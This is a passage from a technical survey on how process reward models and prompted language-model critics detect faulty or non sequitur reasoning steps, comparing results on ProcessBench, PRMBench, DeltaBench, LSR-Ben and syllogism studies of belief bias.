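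A detector can also lose points on ProcessBench for being strict about non sequiturs. *LeanPRM (2026)* describes a verifier that marks the first step without adequate justification, using training labels produced by translating steps into Lean. ProcessBench doesn't count such a step as an error if it is true and harmless. Between two late points in one training run, the number of steps the verifier flagged before ProcessBench's labeled error rose from 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of the verifier's gap on ProcessBench to this difference in rules but doesn't test the explanation, and some of the early flags may simply be wrong. The Lean labels also have faults. For example, one sound step was labeled an error because its translation named a library theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept.

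*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing information about error types. GPT-4o inserted particular faults into correct PRM800K solutions, producing 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted over 92% of the changes. The score combines F1 for bad steps with F1 for good ones, and random guessing gets 50. The table compares people with the best PRM tested, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

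| Category | What the detector has to notice | PRM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | A return to an earlier step | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts known facts | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | A contradiction between two steps | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A rule used where it doesn't hold | 72.2 | 81.3 |
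| Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing premise or condition | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that still looks right | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing, since these are correct alternative solutions | 99.4 | 96.2 |

The categories closest to a non sequitur are a missing premise, where the PRM trails people by 21 points, and a misapplied rule, where it trails by 9. The PRM does better when a bad step is false than when it looks true but lacks support. It does worse still on redundant and circular steps, though neither kind is a non sequitur.

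The best overall score on PRMBench in early 2025 was 68.8, shared by o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, while people scored 83.8. The gap is out of date as a measure of frontier models, but it shows that PRMBench was harder for them than ProcessBench. The faults in its test steps are artificial, so the results may not carry over to natural errors. Many PRMs were also biased towards passing steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, passed 95.5% of good steps but caught only 21.2% of bad ones.

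Song and colleagues also had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions. The PRMs' rankings on this task had almost no relation to their rankings on PRMBench (Somers' D of −0.05). Math-Shepherd scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench but was one of the best at choosing solutions. A paper that reports only how well its PRM chooses solutions therefore gives little evidence that the PRM can find a bad step.

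### Labels that a model gives itself

Human labels are scarce, so one option is to have a partly trained PRM label more data itself. Gan, Zhou and colleagues tested a standard version of this method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K, together with solutions for which only the final answer had a label. During training, they used the PRM's own scores to give the unlabelled steps pseudo-labels, treating a step as correct if it scored 0.9 or more and as incorrect if it scored 0.1 or less.

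This PRM had an F1 of 2.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.6 for a PRM trained only on the human labels. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, so at least one of them was around 2% or lower. The PRM must therefore have either flagged nearly every correct solution or located almost no errors. A plausible reason is that pseudo-labelling began at the start of training, when the PRM's confident scores were unreliable, so it learned from its own early mistakes. It was still better than the human-label PRM at guiding a model's search for solutions in most of the settings tested, which further suggests that finding answers and finding errors are separate skills.

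The paper's own method uses final answers more cautiously. It estimates for each step the probability α that the step breaks a sound line of reasoning and the probability β that it repairs a broken one. If p_(t−1) is the probability that the reasoning was in order before step t, then

p_t = p_(t−1)(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1))β_t

The final answer's label applies only to the last p, and training works backwards from there. This method reached 65.8 with both kinds of label, 58.3 with human labels alone and 56.2 with final-answer labels alone.

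This failure is specific to the recipe, and PRMs do not always need human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models (2026)* reports that a PRM trained without step labels beat the prompted model it learned from by 8 to 14 points of F1, depending on the problem set.

### What mathematics makes easy

All these methods rely on features of mathematics that other subjects often lack. Continuation labels need an answer key, as does the filter that selects written checks for training. Lightman and colleagues expected more complex domains to lack easily checked answers. A mathematics problem also usually states the facts it needs, so a verifier rarely has to decide whether an unstated premise is acceptable. And mathematicians mostly agree about what follows from what. Even on the hardest ProcessBench problems, the first three experts were unanimous on 80% of the correct solutions.

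Mathematics also makes bad steps easier to spot, because a step that doesn't follow usually states something false as well. A verifier can catch "50 − 36 = 24" by redoing the subtraction, without looking at the earlier steps. It could do well on such steps without learning to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. That check is needed to catch "97 is odd, so 97 is prime", where both statements are true but the second doesn't follow from the first.

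Line 4 of the museum chain, which says the café is closed because the museum is, can't be checked by recomputing it. To give it a continuation label, someone would first have to find out whether Ana could have had lunch there. If the café happened to be shut that day, the label would be 1, even though the inference doesn't follow.

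## Prompting a language model to judge each step

A trained verifier learns only what its labels record, and hardly anyone has labelled steps like the one about the café. A prompted critic needs no labels of its own. It receives the question, the chain and written instructions, and replies in ordinary language. For the museum chain, a good critic would give a verdict (the chain is flawed), a location (line 4 is the first bad step) and a reason (a museum's closing is no evidence that the café next door is closed).

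A user can easily change what the critic looks for by editing a sentence of the prompt, but small changes in wording turn the task into a different one. The critic's verdict on the logic can also depend on whether it rates the conclusion as true.

### The reason may not describe a check

*Reasoning Jury* has several models look for flaws and vote on them. For each flaw they agree on, the output lists the statements involved, what went wrong, the evidence, and which models voted for it. It also includes dissenting views. This makes the output much more useful to a reader than a single score from a process reward model (PRM).

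But a critic can give a fluent reason without having checked the step. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how OpenAI's o4-mini explained its judgments of steps that the researchers had altered. The model used phrases such as "does not follow" when it caught an altered step, but it sounded just as confident when it wrongly accepted one, writing that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". Fractions, roots and sums were more common in the steps it caught, and procedural words such as "let" and "substitute" were more common in those it missed. So o4-mini seems to have done best where it could recalculate something, much like the trained verifiers.

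Critics also tend to err by accepting flawed reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whole solutions, and for the best three, 60% to 65% of mistakes involved accepting a wrong solution. These models also rejected some correct solutions that used unusual notation or derivations.

### From the whole chain to one step

With the simplest prompt, the critic reads a whole chain and judges whether it is correct. Ling, Fang and colleagues, in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), tried this with GPT-3.5 on 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each of six problem sets. The model accepted 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones.

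A correct final answer can lead a critic to approve faulty steps. In one problem, GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on even numbers twice in a row. The correct calculation is 50% − 25% = 25%. GPT-3.5 counted two numbers above 3 instead of three, and three pairs of even numbers instead of nine, which gave 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. The two errors cancelled out, so a critic that merely recognised 25% as the answer would pass the chain.

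*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test for this habit. The researchers damage the reasoning and the answer separately, for example by deleting the last quarter of a correct chain and putting the correct answer back at the end. A critic that rejects this chain must have noticed something in the reasoning, because the answer is still right.

Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model, so they devised a format called Natural Program that lets a critic check one step at a time:

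1. The model writes the facts in the question as a numbered list.
2. It answers in numbered steps, and each step begins with the numbers of the statements it relies on.
3. A program extracts one step along with the statements it cites.
4. The model reads only these, after a worked example of checking, and ends its reply with "yes" or "no".
5. The chain passes if every step passes.

Line 4 of the museum chain would cite only line 3, so the critic would receive only "the museum is closed today" and the conclusion about the café, without other lines that could skew its judgment. PARC later applied the same principle to chains without citations.

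| What the critic saw | Worked examples | Valid chains passed | Flawed chains caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 2 | 97% | 7% |
| One step and everything before it | 1 | 66% | 48% |
| One step and its cited premises | 0 | 75% | 31% |
| One step and its cited premises | 1 | 85% | 54% |

The best version still missed almost half of the flawed chains. The third row also complicates the usual account of why the method works. Without the worked example, average accuracy was 53%, about the same as the 52% for judging whole chains, so narrowing the context achieved little until the model had also seen what a check looks like. (The first row isn't an exact comparison, because those chains were ordinary chains-of-thought and not in the Natural Program format.)

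The results also varied between tasks. The best version caught 84% of flawed chains on grade-school problems but only 6% on a task of joining the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues think the letter task is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so little can be cut.

Asking the writer to cite premises also introduces citation errors. In one chain, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but it cited only the statement that April had 0.35 inches less rain than March and left out March's figure. The critic rejected the step. This was strictly correct, since 0.46 doesn't follow from the cited statement alone, but the reasoning was sound and only the citation was wrong. Discarding chains on such grounds lowered the share of correct answers on the grade-school problems from 87.1% to 86.0%.

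### How the wording changes the task

*NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to find bad steps, then trained small networks to recognise such steps from activity inside the model that wrote them. The GPT-5 prompt lists "Logic Non-sequitur" among the errors but limits the judge to deciding whether the statement is false. These instructions conflict for a step like "97 is odd, so 97 is prime", which is a non sequitur with a true conclusion. A judge that follows the restriction will accept this step, and networks trained on its verdicts will probably learn to accept similar ones.

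*AutoData* (2026), a system for choosing training documents, gives the judge a different task. Its prompt defines a reasoning step as a move from premises to a conclusion, excludes mere description, and counts a non sequitur as an error whenever the reasoning is clearly invalid. The judge must also quote the words that make the inference. Under these instructions, the step about 97 should count as an error.

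*Reasoning Jury* grades flaws by how much harm they would do to a model trained on the chain. A flaw is "fatal" if the model would learn a false general rule from it, while an arithmetic slip that affects only one place is "major". The step about 97 would probably be fatal, because the model would learn from it that odd numbers are prime. So the same step could pass, fail or get the worst grade, depending on the prompt. Because the prompt defines what the critic is detecting, a paper that reports a critic's accuracy without the full prompt omits that definition.

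Worked examples don't always help either. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, had 14 models judge syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Average accuracy was 82.7% with no examples and 79.1% with four, although only some of their statistical tests confirmed the drop. The rule for interpreting the critic's reply can also matter. Ling and colleagues counted "not applicable" as a pass, which adds misses. Poddar and colleagues took several votes on each syllogism and counted a tie as "invalid", which adds false alarms.

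### DeltaBench

When Natural Program was introduced, most chains were a few lines long. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on the much longer chains of early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its dataset, DeltaBench, has 1,236 chains averaging about 4,400 tokens. Of these, 562 are about mathematics, 373 about programming, 154 about physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 about general reasoning.

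GPT-4 grouped the steps of each DeltaBench chain into sections, 16 on average, each covering one subtask. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees then marked whether a section contained an error, where the error began and how to correct it. They also recorded whether the section helped reach the answer, and 27% did not. The researchers chose chains likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench doesn't show how common errors are in general.

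| Subject | Most common kind of error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning (25%) | Misunderstanding the problem (16%) |
| Programming | Reasoning (22%) | Formal errors (17%) |
| Physics, chemistry, biology | Misunderstanding the problem (20%) | Knowledge and reasoning (17% each) |
| General reasoning | Reasoning (43%) | Misunderstanding the problem (19%) |

"Reasoning" is the category closest to a non sequitur, though it is broader. The critics were best at detecting calculation errors and generally worst at detecting strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

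The critics had to identify every flawed section, not just the first. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8%. Its recall was 57% and its precision 37%, so most of the sections it flagged were not flawed. Scores fell as chains grew from under 3,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 7,000.

On DeltaBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 19.9%, below GPT-4o's 30.9%, although it was far ahead of GPT-4o on ProcessBench, where the solutions are much shorter and only the first error counts. Newer models have since overtaken every critic in the DeltaBench study, so its scores are no longer a guide to what critics can do.

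### VeryTrace

One response to long chains is to ask the critic less. In Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, a program does whatever checking it can, and a language model answers one narrow question about each remaining inference. The procedure is:

1. A model reads the question without the chain, and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints.
2. A model rewrites the chain as typed steps, mainly calculations and deductions, with the premises of each.
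3. A program redoes the calculations, confirms that every cited premise comes from an earlier step or the question, and tests any constraint that has the form of an equation or inequality.
4. For each deduction, an auditing model sees the premises, the conclusion and the name of a rule, and judges whether the conclusion follows by that rule.
5. If anything fails, the writer gets a report on the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

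The rules include modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, conclude B) and a fallback called "direct" for inferences that fit no other rule. Line 4 of the museum chain would probably become a "direct" deduction from line 3, and the auditor would only have to judge whether the café's closing follows from the museum's.

The first stage hides the chain from the model because a model that has seen it may invent facts to justify its steps. The second stage partly undoes this protection, because its prompt adds to the list any assumption that the chain states or relies on, and a later check tests only whether each assumption is consistent with the context. For example, "The café keeps the museum's hours" is consistent with everything in the museum chain, so line 4 could pass if the rewriting model listed that sentence as an assumption.

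The table shows the share of correct answers when a Qwen reasoning model wrote the chains and did all of VeryTrace's rewriting and auditing. Chain-of-Verification is a simpler method in which a model drafts its own checking questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Planning a robot's route | CLUTRR (family relationships in stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83% | 60% | 36% |
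| Chain-of-Verification | 87% | 70% | 70% |
| VeryTrace | 90% | 89% | 70% |

CLUTRR is the most informative of the three tasks for non sequiturs, because its steps are inferences about meaning, such as working out that a mother's brother is an uncle. On CLUTRR, VeryTrace could run only 3% of the calculation checks by program, compared with 81% on AIME, and it did no better than the simpler method. It did better on the other two tasks, but its lead on AIME, 90% to 87%, is a single problem out of 30.

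These scores are for final answers after repair. Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker alone on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, where it accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. That part is the easiest, and the test measured only whether the checker judged each solution correctly, not whether it located the error.

### Checking research proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested stricter checking on much harder material. The test set has 21 AI-written proofs for FirstProof, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Human experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid.

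Sun's agent doesn't ask a model to spot flaws. It asks the model to write out each step in more detail, without changing the route, on the theory that a bad step will resist this. Each expanded step must sort what it uses into Γ (statements from the proof itself), Σ (results from elsewhere) and T (trivial background facts). A step with conclusion a is valid when

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a

and everything in the three sets holds. The agent marks a step verified only if every outside result has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step flawed, it must produce a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then tries to overturn its own objection. A step it can neither verify nor refute stays open. The proof passes if every step is verified, and fails if a flaw survives the second look or if five further attempts bring no progress.

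All four set-ups below used GPT-5.4. The figures are averages over three trials, and a rejection counted only if the critic also identified a faulty step.

| Set-up | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, standard prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, with instructions to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Sentence by sentence, no structure | 9 | 9 |
| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

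The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to accept 3 of the 11 valid ones. Plain sentence-by-sentence reading also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, but it missed 1 invalid proof and failed to accept 2 valid ones. The set is small, but the results favour reading step by step. They provide little evidence that sorting premises into three sets adds anything.

Sun got better results with a still simpler method, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" rather than to say whether each proof was correct. Gemini judged all 21 proofs correctly. The questions and expert comments were already online, and Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from them. The wording may also have helped, but separating the two explanations would require new proofs.

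The three false alarms all came from unstated premises. One valid proof relied on a certain group being "linear", which specialists in that area take for granted but which isn't true of such groups in general. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts assume are positive in practice, although the problem's definition allows them to be zero. The agent did not add either assumption on its own, but it accepted the first proof when Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. A critic has to know the specialty to judge which premises a specialist would supply, so Weir and colleagues' test of whether a ten-year-old could supply the missing fact doesn't help here.

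Some of the flaws that the agent caught were not non sequiturs. In one proof, the conclusion followed from a general rule about covering spaces (spaces that wrap around another space several times), but the rule doesn't hold for the infinite spaces in question. Finding this kind of fault depends more on having a source to check the rule against than on skill at judging inferences.

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of one invalid proof, and it rejected the proof nine times. But it objected that the faulty claim contradicted earlier statements. That was the wrong reason because the claim was part of a proof by contradiction, where contradictions are supposed to appear.

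### Belief bias

Psychologists showed in the 1980s that people are more likely to accept a syllogism as valid if they believe its conclusion. This belief bias may also explain why the model accepted the syllogism about Djokovic. It would cause a critic to miss bad steps with true conclusions, which a check of the final answer would not catch either.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms to measure how much a conclusion's believability affects judgments of validity. One syllogism was "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on items where logic and believability agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) than on items where they conflict. The gap was under 2 points for four of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini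 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, and 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

Much of that average may not be belief bias. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues grouped the conclusions of these with the unbelievable ones. By their published counts, 64 of the 82 agreeing items are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflicting items are. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, recognising only 16% of the valid syllogisms. The same calculation, applied to every model's precision and recall, gives an expected average gap of about 7 points without belief bias, which leaves about 4 points for belief bias.

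Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a better-balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. One invalid example with a true conclusion is "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines". Their measure compares accuracy A across the four combinations:

content effect = ½ × [A(valid, true) − A(valid, false) + A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true)]

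The measure is 0 if the truth of the conclusion has no effect on the verdict and 1 if it completely determines the verdict. A model that always answers "invalid" scores 0, so the measure avoids the problem with the other study. The underlying error rates show how belief bias affects a detector.

| Model | Invalid accepted, true conclusion | Invalid accepted, false conclusion | Valid rejected, true conclusion | Valid rejected, false conclusion |
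|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 32.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning first | 13.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 9.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning first | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 7.5% |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it missed about a third of the non sequiturs whose conclusions were true but almost none of those whose conclusions were false. Most of this difference disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

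The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. At a given layer, they took the average activations when the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid":

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid

The result is a direction for validity in the space of activations. The same method, applied to the model's judgments of whether single statements are true, gives a direction for plausibility. The cosine similarity of the two directions was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts, it was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations while the model judged a syllogism could flip its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", so the overlap affects behaviour.

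The similarity between the directions doesn't fully explain the content effect, because the effect was much smaller when the models reasoned in writing, even though the directions were about as similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, but they didn't test this.

They also tried to reduce the content effect by adding, at one layer, 1.5 times the difference between the model's average activations when judging validity and when judging truth. The effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy rose by 10 points in Qwen3-14B but only from 81.6% to 82.2% in Qwen2.5-32B, so the larger model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they were more evenly spread. Having that model write out its reasoning raised its accuracy to 94.6% without requiring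 access to its activations.

### Self-checking and shared errors

In Ling and colleagues' study, the model that wrote the chain also checked it. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 more pennies and later another 19, and the question is how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5 took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, converted the quarters, and started from 267 pennies instead of 17. The checking method couldn't detect this error, since the step looks valid if the checker reads "pennies" the same way as the writer.

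Asking the same critic repeatedly catches few additional flaws. On one set of arithmetic problems, raising the number of votes per step from one to ten increased the share of valid chains that passed from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed chains caught only from 38% to 40%. Voting removed some chance false alarms, but most of the misses were evidently not due to chance, because the model kept repeating them. GPT-5.4 similarly accepted one of Sun's invalid proofs repeatedly in all three of the simpler set-ups.

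Combining critics helps more when they make different mistakes. If three critics each miss 30% of bad steps, all three will miss a given bad step 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all miss the same steps. This is a reason to use panels of different models, as in *Reasoning Jury*, although models trained on similar text may still share many errors.

He and colleagues compared how well models criticised their own chains and other models' chains. Three reasoning models all did worse on their own, and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower. Part of this gap may be because DeepSeek-R1's chains were harder for any model to criticise. Only 3% of the errors in them were calculation errors, which critics find most easily, compared with 18% for QwQ, another of the models tested.

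VeryTrace offers some evidence that a model can usefully check itself. When VeryTrace replaced its mechanical checks with more questions to the same Qwen model, the AIME score fell back to 83%, the same as with no checking. But the model still succeeded in about 87% of route-planning trials, compared with 60% without checking. Each route-planning question concerned a small, definite fact, such as whether the robot's position was allowed.

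### Syllogisms and unstated premises

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms correctly. But syllogisms are unusually easy to check because both premises are stated, their forms can be combined in only 64 ways, and the critic is instructed to judge whether the conclusion follows from those premises.

Steps in ordinary reasoning often leave out a premise. "Robins are birds, so they have feathers" needs the premise that all birds have feathers, which any fair reader will supply. "Cars need oil, so they have engines" needs the premise that everything that needs oil has an engine, which is false, since door hinges need oil but have no engines. Both conclusions are true, so a critic can't tell the good step from the bad one by checking whether the conclusion is true. It has to identify the missing premise and decide whether to accept it.

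Belief bias can also affect this decision. If the conclusion is believable, such as that cars have engines, a critic may supply whatever premise completes the argument, correctly judge the completed argument valid, and so miss the non sequitur. The existing evidence suggests that critics err in both directions, overlooking missing premises and rejecting acceptable ones. LLaMa3 missed about 24% of the ProofWriter steps made invalid by a deleted premise, against 5% of those with a planted negation, while Sun's agent rejected premises that specialists accept.

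A better test would delete one premise from each syllogism while keeping every conclusion true. Some of the missing premises would be common knowledge and others would be false. A critic that accepted the robin argument and flagged the car argument would show that it can tell these two kinds of missing premise apart, which complete syllogisms can't test.

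## How much accuracy is lost outside mathematics

Most of the detection scores given so far come from mathematics or logic puzzles. The broadest test outside mathematics is *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same task as ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step.

### The chains and their labels

LSR-Ben has 3,595 chains in nine subsets of about 400 each. Four subsets cover sciences and use questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The other five cover kinds of reasoning. The deductive problems come from FOLIO. In the inductive problems, the solver works out a rule from examples, and in the abductive ones it looks for the root cause of an observation. In the analogical problems, it picks which of four sentences is most analogous to a given one. The mixed problems may need several kinds of reasoning.

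Fifteen models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the chains, and about half the chains contain an error. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first wrong step in each chain and classified the error. If they disagreed, they had two rounds to read each other's reasons and change their answers. Sun and colleagues kept a chain if at least two annotators agreed after that, and discarded about 15% of the chains.

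The museum chain can illustrate the main error types. "Today is Tuesday" would be a factual error, because it contradicts the context. A false claim about how museums generally operate would be a knowledge error. Line 4, which infers that the café is closed, would be a logical error, meaning a conclusion that does not follow from the available information. Logical errors make up 65% of the errors. Another category covers miscalculations.

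A "logical error" is close to a non sequitur, but LSR-Ben's annotators, like MATP's prover, check the conclusion against everything the problem provides, not just the premises that the step relies on. And if a step relies on a false unstated premise, annotators might call it a knowledge error instead. For example, the argument that cars have engines because they need oil could get either label.

### Scores on LSR-Ben and ProcessBench

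The table shows first-error F1. The LSR-Ben figures are averages over the nine subsets. Both general models used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before answering.

| Detector | Kind | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Deductive subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Verifier trained on mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| VersaPRM | Verifier trained on other subjects too | 51.5 | 34.1 | 11.3 |
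| GPT-5.5 | Prompted general model | 80.1 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Prompted general model | 84.4 | 64.4 | 50.1 |

The Qwen verifier had the best average of the 13 trained verifiers, but it loses 41 points. The general models lose about 20. VersaPRM loses only 17, mostly because it starts from a low score. Nobody seems to have published LSR-Ben results for newer models, so the last two rows are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

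GPT-5.5's score on ProcessBench is suspiciously low, since o1-mini already reached 87.9 in 2024. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini, so it may be stricter than the annotators, or something in the test may have put it at a disadvantage. Either would also lower its LSR-Ben score.

The averages hide large differences between subsets.

| Subset | Average steps | Errors that are logical | Qwen verifier | Gemini-3.8-flash |
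|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 12.6 | 44.1% | 48.7 | 69.2 |
| Chemistry | 13.4 | 28.6% | 40.8 | 56.5 |
| Biology | 13.7 | 26.2% | 33.6 | 62.8 |
| Computer science | 13.4 | 39.2% | 46.2 | 72.0 |
| Deductive | 21.1 | 85.7% | 36.7 | 50.1 |
| Inductive | 10.7 | 80.7% | 35.8 | 75.6 |
| Abductive | 13.3 | 94.5% | 8.5 | 73.0 |
| Analogical | 16.6 | 93.9% | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Mixed | 8.0 | 92.5% | 36.7 | 67.7 |

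Most surprisingly, Gemini does worst on the deductive subset. FOLIO's problems require no outside knowledge, so this subset is the purest test of whether a conclusion follows. Many of the mistakes are false alarms, in which Gemini rejects a correct chain. Without extended thinking, it accepted 68.5% of the correct deductive chains, compared with at least 82.5% in every other subset.

Strong general models can do much better on deduction when the chains are shorter and a program supplies the labels. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini-3.1 found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of 100 synthetic symbolic chains of 7 to 10 steps. This measure differs slightly from F1, and synthetic chains are more uniform than chains written by 15 models. Still, the result suggests that an inability to follow logic doesn't explain the low deductive scores.

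### Misses and early flags

Sun and colleagues also report two ways detectors fail on flawed chains. In an early flag, the detector flags a good step before the labelled error. In a miss, it reaches the labelled error but does not flag it, even if it flags a later step. The figures below cover chains whose first error is logical, and the general models did not use extended thinking. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

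| Detector | Early flag | Miss | Error located | Located, among chains with no early flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.8% | 56.4% | 26.8% | 32% |
| VersaPRM | 21.6% | 49.4% | 29.0% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 16.5% | 39.5% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 25.6% | 22.8% | 51.6% | 69% |

The trained verifiers miss about two thirds of the logical errors they reach, whereas the general models catch about 70%. Among the general models, the tendency to flag too early is mainly GPT-5.5's, which is much more likely to do that than to miss an error. Gemini's two rates are nearly equal, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 miss errors at least slightly more often than they flag too early.

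Some early flags may be correct. The model is prompted to find the earliest error, but the prompt doesn't define "error", so a strict model could reasonably flag a gap that the annotators had mentally filled in.

The prompt may also have caused some early flags. In the published version, the instructions number the steps from 0, but the template numbers them from 1. A model that counted from 0 would therefore give a step number that is one too low. Checking how many early flags are exactly one step early would show whether this happened. The numbering can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also flagged about 31% of the error-free chains, where the numbering makes no difference.

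### How much of the gap is poor transfer?

LSR-Ben differs from ProcessBench in more than subject, so these scores have more than one possible explanation. One is that skill at checking mathematics transfers poorly to other subjects.

Its chains are about twice as long, with an average of 13.7 steps against 7.1, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each good step with probability f, independently of the others. It then passes a correct chain of n steps with probability

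(1 − f)^n

On ProcessBench, the Qwen verifier passes about 87% of correct solutions and locates about 71% of errors. With n = 7.1, that makes f about 2%. If the first error typically comes halfway through a chain, the verifier catches about 76% of the bad steps it reaches. The same two rates on chains of 13.7 steps would give:

- Correct chains passed: 76%.
- Errors located: 67%.
- First-error F1: 71.

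The actual F1 is 37.4, so length would account for about 7 of the 41 lost points. For the deductive subset, with 21.1 steps, the same calculation predicts an F1 of 64, but the actual figure is 36.7. The verifier passes 82% of the correct LSR-Ben chains, more than the calculation predicts, and loses points almost entirely by missing bad steps. Results on the mixed subset also suggest that length is not the main cause, since its chains average only 8.0 steps but the verifier does no better on them than on the deductive ones.

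VersaPRM and four other detectors give each step a score, so they need a cut-off to separate correct steps from flawed ones. Sun and colleagues chose a cut-off for each subset using 20 correct and 20 flawed chains. With so few, one chain changes the pass rate in its group by five points. VersaPRM passed only 10.5% of the correct deductive chains, so its cut-off there was probably far too strict, and its deductive score of 11.3 is a poor guide to what it can detect. The Qwen verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts and needs no cut-off.

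Noisy labels would lower every detector's score. All three annotators agree on 76% of LSR-Ben's chains, but this seems to be the figure after rounds of discussion, so agreement was presumably lower at first. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution in ProcessBench only if three experts gave matching verdicts, and the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the solutions kept. These experts also had more training than LSR-Ben's annotators and could consult reference solutions, so ProcessBench's labels are probably cleaner, though nobody has measured the difference.

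The Qwen verifier scores 8.5 on abductive chains and locates 4.5% of the errors. Gemini scores 73.0 on the same chains with the same labels, so neither chain length nor label noise can explain the Qwen verifier's low score. The verifier has evidently not learned to recognise a bad inference from effect to cause.

On inductive chains it makes the opposite mistake, passing only 30.5% of the correct ones. Most of the other verifiers trained on mathematics do as badly or worse, while the four strongest general models pass 72% to 83%. Generalising from a few examples is a mistake in a mathematical proof, so verifiers trained on mathematics may have learned to reject it. That would again be the problem with the strict sense of "non sequitur". Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the long lists of numbers in these problems may cause the errors instead.

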